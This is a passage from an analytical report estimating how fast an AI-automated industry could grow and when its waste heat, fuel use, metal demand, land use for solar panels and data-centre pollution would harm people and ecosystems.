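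Better technology could shorten the doubling time to weeks. Binder estimates the limit using solar power, because energy production is the slowest part of his model to copy itself. A conventional solar farm takes about a year to generate the energy used to build it, largely because its panels have to last decades outdoors. Binder designed a system that has to last only one year. Its panels are plastic film, unrolled on the ground and stapled down. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4.1 million joules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

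Batteries, converters and 1,000 km of transmission line raise the payback time to 10.4 days. The factories that make the equipment also take energy to build. When industry grows quickly its factories are young, and each has had little time to spread that energy over its output. Binder's figures give the equation

1 = 10.4λ + 154λ²

where λ is the growth rate per day. The 154 represents the factories. Solving for λ gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise that to 16. Even with up to 12 days of transport at each step of the supply chain, his designs double in somewhere between ten days and a month.

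The estimate of a few weeks assumes unlimited robot labour and a kind of thin-film solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It also covers only the energy system, and the whole economy could grow much more slowly if chips, robots or vehicles take longer to copy. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on speed than a prediction. Yearly doubling is better supported because it relies on methods that factories have already used at scale.

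### The case for slow growth

Most economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1 percent to US output over a decade. The IEA, working with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, modelled the economic growth caused by AI and found that it would make world energy demand 1 to 4 percent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The increase is less than 1 TW, partly because the growth would be concentrated in rich countries and in office work, which needs little energy per dollar earned.

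In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that the 1 percent estimate in effect assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for ten years. He thinks that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that it may not, but considers this a question about technology rather than economics.

Economists also raise the problem of *cost disease*. When machines make some things very cheaply, people spend a growing share of their income on things machines cannot make, such as live music or childcare. Growth in the total value of output then depends on the slowest parts of the economy. Binder accepts this but points out that physical output can still grow rapidly. His reply is especially strong for waste heat, because the price of services doesn't change how much heat a steel mill gives off.

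Binder's answer to partial automation is weaker. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. But 20 times today's energy use is only 0.4 PW, less than the 0.64 PW that would warm Earth by 1 K. For industry to reach 4 PW, people could be needed for no more than one task in 200. The heat argument therefore depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks during the 20-fold expansion, which Binder expects and which is plausible.

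He also expects that slow adoption would delay the expansion by only a few years, and that competition would make it hard for governments to prevent. But an input-output table can't show whether either is true. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) similarly argues that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables rule out only one reason for slow growth, that factories could not physically copy themselves fast enough.

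### From doublings to dates

World energy use would have to double about five times to reach 0.64 PW, seven to eight times to reach 4 PW, and nine to ten times to reach 10 to 20 PW, where a runaway greenhouse could begin. The table starts from 20 TW and assumes that energy use grows as fast as industry.

| Energy use | Doublings | Every 32 years (historical) | Every 2 years | Every year | Every month |
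|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 PW (1 K of warming) | 5.0 | 160 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| 4 PW (about 6 K) | 7.6 | 245 years | 15 years | 7.6 years | 8 months |
| 10 PW (runaway, low estimate) | 9.0 | 287 years | 18 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| 20 PW (runaway, higher estimate) | 10.0 | 319 years | 20 years | 10 years | 10 months |

These times are counted from when the whole economy begins growing at the stated rate, not from today. Binder's transition to that rate would add several years. If the first two doublings take 6.6 years and each later one takes 1.2, energy use reaches 4 PW about 13 years after full automation. If each later doubling takes 2.2 years, it takes 19 years. If full automation came in 2035, the dates would be 2048 and 2054. Binder thinks nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, a gap about as long as the whole expansion.

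Greater efficiency would delay these dates only slightly. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires, and even halving every industry's energy use would delay each date by just one doubling time.

Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of 67 years to reach their Kelvin limit cannot be compared directly with this table. They assume growth of 15 percent a year, the recent rate for data-centre electricity, but start from the 633 exajoules a year that the whole world uses, including petrol for cars and coal for steel. Data centres used only about 1.75 exajoules in 2025. Growing at 15 percent, they would take 39 years to reach 633 exajoules a year, and so 106 years to reach the limit. Nachtrieb and Smith do separate AI from other energy use in their simulation, where everything else grows 2 percent a year.

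Their limit is also too high, so the two errors partly cancel. At 15 percent a year, data centres would grow from today's 55 GW to 4 PW in about 75 years and to 10 to 20 PW in 81 to 85 years. The current data-centre boom could cause dangerous heat around the end of the century if it somehow kept up that pace. Dangerous heat by mid-century would require robots to start building the rest of the economy too.

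### How long the oceans would take to warm

Boiling the oceans, which people often mention when they imagine AI ruining the climate, would take far longer than making Earth too hot for people. The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water, averaging roughly 4 °C. Each kilogram takes about 4,000 joules to warm by 1 K, so heating all of it to 100 °C would take 5 × 10²⁶ joules. An industry releasing 100 PW, 5,000 times today's energy use, would need about 160 years to do this, even if no heat escaped to space. Evaporating the water would take another 3 × 10²⁷ joules, or nearly 1,000 years.

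The air and surface water would warm much sooner. The table shows how long 4 PW of heat would take to warm each by 1 K if each absorbed all the heat.

| What warms | Heat needed for 1 K | Time at 4 PW |
|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere | 5 × 10²¹ J | 2 weeks |
| Top 100 metres of the oceans | 1.5 × 10²³ J | 14 months |
| The whole ocean | 5.4 × 10²⁴ J | 43 years |

The seven-year delay caused by the top 100 metres of ocean matters more when growth is fast. If heat output grows at a rate r per year, the warming at any moment is the warming that the current output would eventually cause, divided by (1 + 7r). The next table shows how long after industry reaches 4 PW the warming reaches 6 K, if growth continues.

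| Industry doubles every | Wait after reaching 4 PW | Heat output by then |
|---|---|---|
| 32 years | 6.5 years | 4.6 PW |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 14 PW |
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 23 PW |
| 1 month | 6 months | 240 PW |

If industry doubled every year, Earth would have warmed by only about 1 K when industrial heat output passed 4 PW. By the time Earth had warmed by 6 K, industry would be releasing 23 PW, more than the estimated threshold for a runaway greenhouse. At that point, someone would have to shut down most of the industry, because stopping growth would not be enough.

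These waits are rough because they use the standard climate sensitivity, which may not hold so close to a runaway. With monthly doublings, the heat would not have time to mix down to 100 metres, so the surface would warm sooner than the table shows. Land, where most people and factories are, would also warm before the sea.

### Would fuel run out first?

Nachtrieb and Smith list the energy in the world's remaining fuel resources, which include deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit.

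| Fuel | Energy | How long it would last at 4 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, in today's reactors | 5,600 EJ | 16 days |
| Natural gas | 27,400 EJ | 11 weeks |
| Oil | 33,400 EJ | 3 months |
| Coal | 578,000 EJ | 4.6 years |
| Deuterium in seawater | 15.8 trillion EJ | 125 million years |

Industry would run out of coal, oil, gas and uranium before its heat became dangerous if it grew slowly, but not if it grew fast, because faster growth takes less fuel in total to reach a given size. When an industry doubles every year, its most recent year accounts for half of all the energy it has ever used. Such an industry would need about 180,000 EJ in total to reach 4 PW, less than a third of the coal. Doubling every two years would take 360,000 EJ. At the historical rate, the total would be about 5.8 million EJ, nine times all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in the table.

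Digging up the coal fast enough would be harder than finding it. In the year before industry reached 4 PW, it would burn over 3 trillion tonnes of coal, about 500 times what the world uses in a year now. Proved reserves, the coal that companies can mine profitably today, come to about 1 trillion tonnes, enough for industry to keep doubling every year until it reached roughly 0.6 PW. The remaining coal lies in deeper and thinner seams. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that coal mining would need four times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times the size of today's.

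Burning that much coal would also release around 17 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, five times what the air now holds. If half of it stayed in the air, it would add nearly as much forcing as the waste heat. A coal-powered expansion would therefore overheat people well before it reached 4 PW.

Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that 1,500 billion barrels remain, about as much as people have already used, and that building an economy twice the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion. A fivefold expansion would need more oil than remains. He expects industry to switch to electricity, which would slow growth but not stop it. A reader pointed out that chemical plants can also turn coal or gas into oil.

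Fusion would remove the fuel limit almost completely. By Nachtrieb and Smith's count, each cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams, or 16.4 moles, of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusing one mole all the way to helium and ordinary hydrogen releases 694 billion joules, so the deuterium in all seawater could supply 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That is about 4,000 times the heat needed to boil the seawater away. An industry that doubled every year could run on deuterium for some 34 doublings, but would reach the runaway threshold after nine or ten.

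Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, and the first ones will probably burn deuterium and tritium together, which ignite more easily than deuterium alone. Binder also doubts that fusion plants could multiply quickly, because they are likely to be large and slow to build. Without fusion, an industry that needed more energy than coal could supply would have to rely mainly on sunlight, which adds less new heat.

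### Would metals run out first?

Unlike fuel, metals can be reused, but each doubling of factories and power lines needs about as much new metal as all the earlier doublings combined. The cost of mining a tonne of metal is roughly inversely proportional to the ore's metal content, since miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock if it holds half as much metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses this rule to estimate how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew.

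| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths, platinum-group metals | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Even the larger increases would have little effect on growth over this range, because mining is only about 1 percent of US output. Binder calculates that costlier minerals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. He concludes that mineral shortages would not prevent an industrial explosion.

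This is convincing for a tenfold expansion, but ten times today's energy use is only 0.2 PW. Reaching 4 PW takes a 200-fold expansion, for which the table is no guide. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use. Two hundred times that would be 160 billion tonnes, but estimates of all the copper in minable deposits, including undiscovered ones, are 5 or 6 billion tonnes. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An industry of 4 PW would therefore have to use about a thirtieth as much copper per watt as today's economy.

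Binder's minimal solar power system shows that power generation, at least, could use much less copper. It needs 0.9 grams of copper per watt, while today's economy holds about 40 grams for each watt of energy it uses. The table gives his metal requirements for 1 PW, and the same figures scaled to 4 PW, in millions of tonnes.

| Metal | For 1 PW | For 4 PW | Reserves | Known resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
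| Iron | 27,500 | 110,000 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 880 | 3,500 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 260 | 1,040 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 12 | 50 | 6 | not given |

Known copper would run out at about 1.7 PW and known nickel at about 1.4 PW, before the heat became deadly in most places. Undiscovered deposits could supply enough copper for 4 PW, but not also for the factories, robots and computers that would use the power. Metal-rich nodules on the Pacific floor hold another 230 million tonnes of copper and 270 million of nickel, not enough for one more doubling. Caesium, used in the design's solar cells, would run out before 100 TW, though Binder thinks cells without it should be possible.

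Aluminium is the obvious substitute for copper. It makes up about 8 percent of Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carries the same current at about half the weight, although it has to be thicker. Most overhead power lines already use it, and aluminium motors are only about 30 percent larger than copper ones. The rare earths in small, powerful magnets are harder to replace, because magnets made without them deliver about a tenth of the magnetic energy. An industry built mainly of iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon could probably grow large enough to overheat the planet, but it would have to redesign much of its equipment along the way, and each redesign could delay it.

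## Does solar power avoid the heat limit, and how much land would it take?

For each unit of electricity, solar panels on land would add about a third as much heat to Earth as nuclear plants, and panels floating on the open sea would add almost none. But even closely packed panels would need about a sixth of all land to generate 1 PW, so an industry that ran on land-based solar power would probably push people off their farmland before its heat became deadly.

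### How a solar panel heats the planet

The ground reflects some of the sunlight that reaches it and turns the rest into heat. A solar panel as dark as the ground beneath it absorbs the same amount of sunlight. It turns perhaps a quarter of that into electricity, which becomes heat in the factory or data centre that uses it. This moves some of the heat elsewhere but doesn't increase the total energy Earth absorbs.

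Most panels are darker than the ground they cover, so they also catch sunlight that would have escaped. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as:

Qs = P(A − As)/(1 − As)

Qs is the extra heat, and P is the sunlight the panels absorb. A is the original albedo of the surface, and As is the albedo of the panels. If A is 0.3 and As is 0.05, each watt of absorbed sunlight adds 0.26 W of heat (0.25/0.95).

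Balbi and Lingam count all the absorbed sunlight as useful power, which would require perfect panels. A panel that is 25 percent efficient has to absorb 4 W to deliver 1 W of electricity, and so adds about 1 W of heat. A nuclear plant adds about 3 W of heat for each watt of electricity, 2 W on site and 1 W later as the electricity turns into heat.

The value of 0.3 is the albedo of the whole planet, and more than three-quarters of it comes from clouds and air. Panels on the ground lie beneath the clouds, so the ground's albedo is a better value for A. The table uses typical ground albedos and the same 25-percent-efficient panels.

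| Source of electricity | Albedo before panels | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | – | 3 W |
| Panels on desert sand | 0.35 | 1.3 W |
| Panels on cropland | 0.20 | 0.6 W |
| Panels on forest | 0.12 | 0.3 W |
| Panels on open sea | 0.06 | less than 0.1 W |

The choice of albedo matters even more if panels cover the whole planet. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would then absorb an extra 30 percent of all incoming sunlight, about 100 W/m². But the surface reflects only about 23 W/m² of sunlight back to space, so panels below the clouds could add no more than that. The total would be 12 PW, which is still about the margin between today's climate and a runaway greenhouse.

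The figure for forest is misleadingly low because it leaves out the carbon stored in the trees. A million square kilometres of tropical forest holds roughly 15 billion tonnes of carbon. If clearing the forest released all of it and half stayed in the air, the carbon dioxide would add about twice as much forcing as the dark panels.

Each watt of solar power beamed from space to Earth adds a watt of new heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet. The air and the receiving station also absorb some of the beam on the way, which adds more. That is no worse than panels in a desert, but a shortage of land would limit the growth of beamed power much less. Using the power for computers in orbit would keep most of the heat off Earth.

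For now, solar power cools the planet on balance. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide*, by Wei, Ziegler and colleagues (2024), concludes that the panels installed so far have darkened the land only slightly. *Net radiative forcing from widespread deployment of photovoltaics* (2009) finds that the greenhouse gases panels avoid by replacing fossil fuels matter more than the darkening. However, once an industry has replaced its fossil fuels, each new panel on bright ground adds heat without avoiding further emissions to offset it.

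### Effects on temperature and rain

Climate modellers can describe a panel by its *effective albedo*, which counts sunlight converted to electricity as reflected. A panel that reflects 5 percent of sunlight and converts 30 percent of the rest has an effective albedo of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.335. If the ground's albedo is lower than that, the site cools even though the panel is nearly black. The electricity still becomes heat somewhere, so a simulation that omits this heat underestimates the planet's temperature.

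Aixue Hu of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and his colleagues simulated solar panels across the world's deserts and cities in *Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016), with and without the heat from using the electricity. Without that heat, deserts cooled by 2 °C and the planet by 0.34 °C, according to The Cullman Times' *Surprising study finds that solar energy can also cause climate change* (2015). Desert rainfall fell by 20 percent. With the heat included, the planet warmed by 0.09 °C. Cities warmed by more than 1 °C, according to Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015). A smaller set of panels, which Hu thought more realistic, cooled the planet by only 0.04 °C.

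In the Sahara, a different simulation found local warming. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate, vegetation cover*, presented these results:

| Share of the Sahara covered | Electricity | Change in the Sahara | Global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91 TW | +1.5 °C, 37 mm more rain a year | 0.16 °C |
| 50% | 218 TW | +2.5 °C, 146 mm more rain a year | 0.39 °C |

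At the standard climate sensitivity, adding 1.3 W of heat per watt of electricity would warm the planet by 0.18 °C and 0.43 °C in the two cases. These figures are close to the simulated warming partly by coincidence, because the simulations also include the effect of new plants. At the rate in the table, generating 1 PW of solar power in deserts would warm Earth by about 1.8 °C.

According to Lu and Smith's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, dark panels heat the desert, the hot air rises, and moist air flows in from the sea and brings rain. Plants then spread and darken the ground further. A similar feedback kept much of the Sahara green until about 5,000 years ago. An earlier simulation, from 2018, had found that panels could start this process once they covered 20 percent of the desert. The simulated system, which also included wind turbines, produced about 82 TW (EnergyTrend,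 2018).

In Lu's simulations, the tropical rain belt moved north, and the Amazon lost about as much rain as the Sahara gained. Tropical cyclones struck North America and East Asia more often. Arctic sea ice shrank by 0.7 percent when solar panels covered a fifth of the Sahara and by 5.3 percent when they covered half. The model left out Saharan dust, which fertilises the Amazon, so a greener desert could, by releasing less dust, harm the forest more than these results suggest.

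Very large solar farms could also reduce their own output. Lu and colleagues estimate that the larger farm could lose up to 13 percent of its power if plants were allowed to shade the panels. *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential* found that changes in cloud cover would reduce the potential for solar power in places including southern Europe, India, Japan and the southwestern United States.

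More efficient panels can have the opposite local effect. In *Large-scale photovoltaic deployment in the Taklamakan Desert could intensify regional water stress*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated panels across most of the Tarim Basin in northwestern China, leaving out only protected areas, forest and steep slopes. Panels with an efficiency of 30 percent or more cooled the desert by up to 1.5 °C, according to pv magazine's *Large-scale PV could intensify water stress in China's Tarim Basin* (2026). The cooler air tended to sink, which suppressed rain. Plants died back and gave off less moisture, which made the region drier still. In the populated areas around the desert, rainfall and runoff could fall by more than 30 percent.

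The Sahara and Tarim results are compatible. *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim* (Samanta and Rehfeld, 2026) modelled panels on varying fractions of the world's land and found warming at low panel efficiency, cooling at high efficiency and a mixture of the two at efficiencies in between. But the cooling depends on using the electricity elsewhere. If robots built their factories beside the panels, the electricity used there would heat the desert.

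Existing solar farms have much smaller effects. *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare 116 large farms with the land around them. Albedo fell by 0.016 on average, 0.025 on barren land, and 0.088 at the most affected site, in Arabia. The surface was about half a degree cooler by day. A separate analysis of many studies, reported by pv magazine, found no significant change in air temperature, although one field study in California recorded air up to 3 °C warmer.

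Gaps between the rows of panels probably explain much of why the change in albedo was small, and some satellite pixels also include land outside the farms. Panels laid edge to edge would darken the ground far more.

### How much land it would take

Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would generate about 6 PW, averaged over day and night. That is 40 W/m² across 149 million square kilometres. He assumes average sunlight of 200 W/m² and panels that convert 25 percent of it, then subtracts a fifth for dust, heat and other losses.

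| Electricity | Land needed at 40 W/m² | Share of all land | Similar in area to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.5 million km² | 0.3% | Spain |
| 0.64 PW | 16 million km² | 11% | the world's cropland |
| 1 PW | 25 million km² | 17% | North America |
| 4 PW | 100 million km² | 67% | Asia, Africa and North America |

Today's solar farms need about four times as much land. Lu and colleagues list the Bhadla Solar Park in India, with a capacity of 2.245 GW on 57 square kilometres, or 39 W/m² at peak output in strong sun. Over a whole year, including nights, such a park averages less than 10 W/m². Lu and colleagues say about 8,000 Bhadlas would meet the world's energy use of 18.4 TW, but they treat peak output as the average, and the true number is closer to 40,000.

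Binder's plastic panels save space because they lie flat, with no gaps between rows. Generating 1 PW at the density of today's solar farms would take two-thirds of Earth's land.

Doubling the efficiency of solar panels would halve the area they need, but one more doubling of industry would cancel the saving. Reaching Forethought's ceiling of 60 PW would require panels on both land and sea to capture nearly two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

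### Deserts or open sea

Deserts are the obvious place to build solar farms first, because they have little cloud and little farmland. The solar farms in Lu's simulations produced nearly 50 W/m². The world's deserts outside the polar regions cover roughly 20 million square kilometres, so filling them would generate about 1 PW. An industry that doubled every year would need the same area again a year later. Panels also add more heat in deserts than anywhere else, and people already live along the deserts' rivers and edges.

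The open sea has far more room, and covering it with panels would barely change its albedo because water is nearly as dark as a panel. At 40 W/m², the world's 361 million square kilometres of ocean could supply about 14 PW while adding only about 0.6 PW of heat, enough to warm the planet by roughly 1 K.

That low figure applies to the planet as a whole. If factories on land used the electricity, heat that sunlight would have released at sea would be released on land instead. Moving 1 PW of heat from sea to land would add nearly 7 W/m² averaged over all land, and more near the factories. Winds would carry some of this heat back out to sea, but the places where people live would still warm more than the planet as a whole.

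Building at sea is harder because the panels would need floats that could survive storms and salt, and the power would have to travel long distances. In Binder's design, a system with 3,000 km of transmission line takes nearly three times as long to generate as much energy as was used to build it as one with 1,000 km. Robots could avoid the need for long transmission lines by building floating factories, but they would still have to bring in the metal.

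Covering large parts of the ocean would also shade the plankton that feed most marine life and reduce the evaporation that supplies much of the world's rain. The centres of the ocean basins would be the least damaging sites because they have few nutrients and little plankton. None of the solar farm simulations described above put panels on the sea, so the effect on rainfall is especially uncertain.

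### What happens to food

A field can earn far more from solar panels than from crops. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, worth perhaps $700. At 40 W/m², panels on the same hectare would generate 3,500 megawatt-hours a year, worth $35,000 even at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Farmers could not outbid an industry with a use for that much power, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

The change could also come quickly. If panels covered 3 percent of the world's cropland and their area doubled every year, they would cover all of it in about five years. World harvests contain more than twice the calories that people need, so people could survive the loss of perhaps half the cropland if they shared what remained. But at that rate, panels would spread from half the cropland to all of it in a single year.

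In principle, indoor farms powered by solar panels could feed everyone. A wheat field produces about 0.16 W/m² of food energy. An indoor farm that turned 2 percent of its electricity into food energy would produce 0.8 W for each square metre of panels, five times as much. Feeding everyone this way would take 40 TW of electricity and a million square kilometres of panels, equal to about 6 percent of today's cropland. However, today's indoor farms mostly grow salad and herbs rather than staple crops.

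Panels and plants can share the ground if the rows are far enough apart. *Triple win* (Liu and Liu, 2024) describes desert solar farms in China where shade cuts evaporation by 20 to 30 percent, and crops grow or animals graze under the panels. Xu and colleagues found that greenness fell at 98 of their 116 sites, by about 8 percent on average, but rose at around a third of the sites in East and South Asia. *Increased terrestrial ecosystem carbon storage associated with global utility-scale photovoltaic installation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links solar farms to more carbon in plants and soil. But leaving room for plants means generating less power per hectare, and an industry short of land would have reason to put the rows closer together.

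### What happens to wild species

Ecologists often estimate extinctions from the *species-area relationship*, the observation that larger areas hold more species, though not in proportion to their size:

number of species = c × areaᶻ

The constant c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z is usually between 0.15 and 0.35. Suppose industry generated 4 PW from land and left a third of the land untouched. With z at 0.25, the share of species remaining would be (1/3)^0.25, or 0.76, so about 24 percent would die out. With z at 0.15 the loss would be 15 percent, and with z at 0.35 it would be 32 percent.

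This estimate treats all land as equally rich in species. Panels in the Sahara would eliminate far fewer species than panels on the same area of the Amazon, where many insects and plants live nowhere else. The formula also assumes that the remaining land stays unchanged. A forest that kept all its land would still lose species if it lost its rain or if roads and power lines cut it into small pieces.

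Another problem with reading the formula backwards is that it overestimates how many species disappear at once, as Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed in 2011. When ecologists survey a growing area, they count a species as soon as they find one member. To wipe out the species, industry has to destroy the homes of all its members, which usually takes more land.

Some species that survive at first die out decades later because their remaining populations are too small. If industry doubled every year or two, it would cover the land before most of these extinctions happened, so counting extinctions during the expansion would give little warning.

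### Is losing land a shortage or a form of degradation?

A farmer whose field disappears under panels loses it to exploitation competition, and would go hungry even if the weather never changed.

The Amazon drought in Lu's simulations is habitat degradation. Solar farms across the ocean change the winds, so the forest's rain falls somewhere else. The forest keeps its land and sunlight, and nobody uses up its rain. The trees still lack water, just as they would if industry had consumed it. Distinguishing habitat degradation from resource consumption therefore also requires knowing whether industry used up the missing resource or changed the conditions that supplied it.

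A solar farm can both add heat and damage habitat, and protecting against one harm may make the other worse. A limit on heat alone would steer industry away from deserts and towards cropland, forest and sea, because panels add the least heat on dark surfaces. If governments protected land but did not limit heat, industry might turn to nuclear power, which adds two to five times as much heat as panels on desert or cropland.

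Solar panels on land would cause a land shortage before they reached the heat limit. If the world's land reflects a fifth to a quarter of the sunlight that reaches it, covering all of it with panels would add roughly 4 to 5 PW of heat and eventually warm Earth by 6 to 8 K. At about that much warming, the worst days of the year become dangerous for healthy young adults in most inhabited places, but by then no farmland would be left. For heat to drive people out while they still had farmland, most of the energy would have to come from nuclear plants, from space, or from panels at sea that powered factories on land.

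## What pollution does AI infrastructure cause now, and what would a much larger industry cause?

Today's data centres can warm the air by about a degree for a few hundred metres downwind. Their gas turbines pollute the air nearby, and their cooling can strain local water supplies. If the industry grew many times larger on fossil fuel, its carbon dioxide and smoke would usually harm people before its waste heat did. Burning that fuel could not use up the oxygen in the air, because the fuel would run out first.

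### Do data centres heat their surroundings?

The best-known measurement, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), used NASA satellite readings from 2004 to 2024 to compare the surface temperature around data centres after they opened with the average for the five years before. It removed seasonal swings and left out centres in dense urban areas. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average and 9.1 °C warmer in the most extreme case. Warming of 1 °C extended 4.5 km from the centres, and weaker warming reached 10 km. The study counted 343 million people within that distance. *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026) reported the objection that construction explains much of the warming.

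Surface temperature is the temperature of the ground, a roof or a treetop, and on a sunny day it can differ greatly from air temperature. In *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard*, Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025) warn against using surface temperature to judge the danger to people in cities. Marinoni and colleagues also assumed that heat from the servers caused the change, and did not compare data centres with new warehouses or factories.

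The blogger Andy Masley checked whether server heat could cause the 1.5 °C of warming that the satellite study found. A large data centre draws 100 MW and releases it as heat. Spread over a circle 1.6 km in radius, that is 12.5 W/m². A surface outdoors loses at least 10 W/m² for each degree it warms, so keeping the circle 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 W/m², more than the data centre could supply even if all its heat went into the ground. Masley guesses that 2 to 5 percent would reach the ground, which would cause 0.02 to 0.05 °C of warming.

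That sum rules out server heat as the cause of the warming around the centres in the satellite study, most of which were much smaller than 100 MW. Server heat could matter more at the sites now under construction. By the same method, Meta's 2.3 GW centre in Louisiana would warm a circle of that size by 0.5 to 1.2 °C, though the campus itself would cover much of the circle.

Masley attributes the warming in the satellite data to sunlit roofs and car parks, which are hotter than grass. If they are 20 °C hotter and fill a tenth of a satellite pixel, the pixel's average rises by 2 °C even though the remaining grass is no warmer. But the satellite record shows a sudden jump in the month a centre opens, and builders usually finish roofs and paving over a longer period. Masley admits he can't explain the jump. Server heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually fill a new centre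 with servers over months or years.

Jiawei Jing and colleagues found a different effect from new buildings in a Japanese study that used control sites and 13 years of satellite images to follow 12 data centres near Tokyo, as Harper (2026) reports in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. By day the sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after the centres opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night the sites' surface temperature hardly changed, and clusters several kilometres across warmed by less than 0.3 °C.

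Night readings are a better test of server heat because the sun is not warming the roofs and, as *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) notes, surface and air temperatures follow each other more closely. In drier and more continental climates, Jing's team found that the night warming began during construction, before any servers were running. They calculate that the regional warming in the satellite study would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres can release. Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, so it would be useful for researchers without ties to developers to repeat the work.

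Exhaust from data centres warms the air close to the buildings. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports measurements around four data centres in the Phoenix area. Between June and October 2025, David Sailor and his colleagues drove cars fitted with fast thermometers around the sites, measuring upwind and downwind at the same time. The centres drew between 36 and 169 MW, and their cooling equipment blew out air 8 to 14 °C hotter than its surroundings. Downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than upwind air, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The researchers could detect the difference for about 500 metres.

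Four sites in one hot season are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the exhaust from that of the building and its paving. But the result fits Jing's, which also allows for just under 1 °C of air warming within a few hundred metres of the vents. Even that much warming matters in a city as hot as Phoenix, because people downwind run their air conditioners harder.

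Data centres warm their surroundings both by replacing vegetation and by releasing waste heat, and the two causes need different remedies. The loss of vegetation is considerable. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, took about 1,200 acres of farmland, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). A pale roof or a belt of trees can offset the warming from this loss, but neither reduces the waste heat, which grows with the power the centre draws.

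### Turbines and water

Companies that don't want to wait for a grid connection often burn gas on site. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and brought in as many as 35 gas turbines before it had an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year if they ran constantly. The estimate is not based on measurements at the exhaust.

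Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to look for the effect, in an analysis TIME published in 2025. Peak nitrogen dioxide concentrations around the site had risen 79 percent since the centre opened, but the average had risen only 3 percent. Peaks depend heavily on the weather, and the district has other large sources of pollution, so the 79 percent rise is hard to attribute to the turbines alone. The city's own tests found no dangerous levels of pollution. Critics replied that the tests covered only two days and left out ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides in sunlight.

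In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt, that limit is roughly a tenth of what the Law Center had estimated for the larger fleet. The difference comes mostly from catalysts in the exhaust, so this kind of pollution depends heavily on the equipment owners choose or are required to install.

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) estimates that air pollution from US data centres and from generating their electricity could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. This modelled estimate depends on how fast demand grows and which power stations meet it. The Green Screen Coalition's statement *Within Bounds*, signed by more than 100 organisations, demands that data centres stop using fossil fuels, including in backup diesel generators.

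Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023. Generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more, though this includes evaporation from the reservoirs of hydroelectric dams, much of which would have happened anyway. Irrigation on US farms consumes about 1,500 times as much water as data centres consume directly. Water use by data centres is therefore a local problem, which can be serious in a dry district where a single centre takes a large share of the supply.

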